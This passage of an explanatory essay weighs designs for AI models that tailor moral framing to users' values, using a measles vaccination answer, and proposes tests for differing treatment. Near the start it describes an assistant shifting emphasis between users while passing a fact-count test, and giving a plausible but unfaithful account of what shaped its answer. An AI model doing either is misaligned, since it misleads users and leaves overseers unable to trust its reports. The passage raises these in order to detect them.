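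Counting facts also misses changes of emphasis. An assistant could put the 3 in 100 figure in the first sentence for one user and at the end of a long answer for another, and still pass. Testers could catch the clearest cases by recording where each fact appears and how many words each side of the question gets.

Contested policies need a different list in the first step. For universal healthcare, the developer could ask supporters and opponents for their best arguments, then check whether the assistant still presents the strongest ones from both sides to users with different values. Requests for only one side would be a separate case, because OpenAI and Anthropic let the assistant argue one side when asked.

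The sixth step may be the hardest to score because an assistant can give a plausible explanation without knowing what influenced its answer. Developers could check by deleting the note about loyalty and asking the measles question again. If the assistant mentions neighbors just as often without the note, the note probably wasn't the reason it mentioned them.

### Four ways to design the answer

The simplest design gives everybody the same answer. It is inexpensive, needs no notes about anyone's values, and makes the cross-profile test easy to interpret, because any consistent difference is a fault. The developer loses little persuasive power, since personal information added less than half a percentage point in the largest experiments. But the design works less well for people who don't share the answer's moral assumptions. For example, a parent who distrusts health officials may stop reading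 at "according to the CDC".

An assistant could instead show several frames side by side and let the parent decide which reasons matter. This avoids guessing the parent's values and lets users see how people unlike them think about the question. However, the four measles answers total almost 250 words, compared with 33 for the plain one. Stating the figures once and giving each moral reason one sentence would shorten this, but a parent who only wanted a number would still have to read past four reasons to vaccinate. Four reasons on the same side could also feel more like a campaign than an explanation.

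Asking first is more accurate than guessing and lets users know why the assistant chose a frame, but it adds a turn to the conversation. In the 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and often to answer straight away, stating an assumption the user can correct. For measles, that would mean giving the figures immediately and then asking, "Would it help to go through what this means for your child, or for people around you?" The parent can ignore the question and still have the figures. If the assistant saves the parent's reply, it may be storing sensitive information, and it could apply a passing concern to later questions.

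With disclosed tailoring, the assistant picks a frame and explains why: "You've told me that your community matters a lot to you, so here is how vaccination affects it." The parent can correct a wrong note, and the assistant meets Anthropic's disclosure test. But the assistant can still guess wrong, and in the experiments on personalized advertisements, warnings made little difference to how persuasive people found the ads. A disclosure with every answer would become tiresome, and people would soon stop reading it. OpenAI prefers that the assistant use context silently, which avoids that annoyance but gives up the disclosure.

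Developers can combine these designs. For a factual question, an assistant could give everyone the same core answer and add a moral frame only if the user asks for one. It could ask about users' values only when they want help with a decision.
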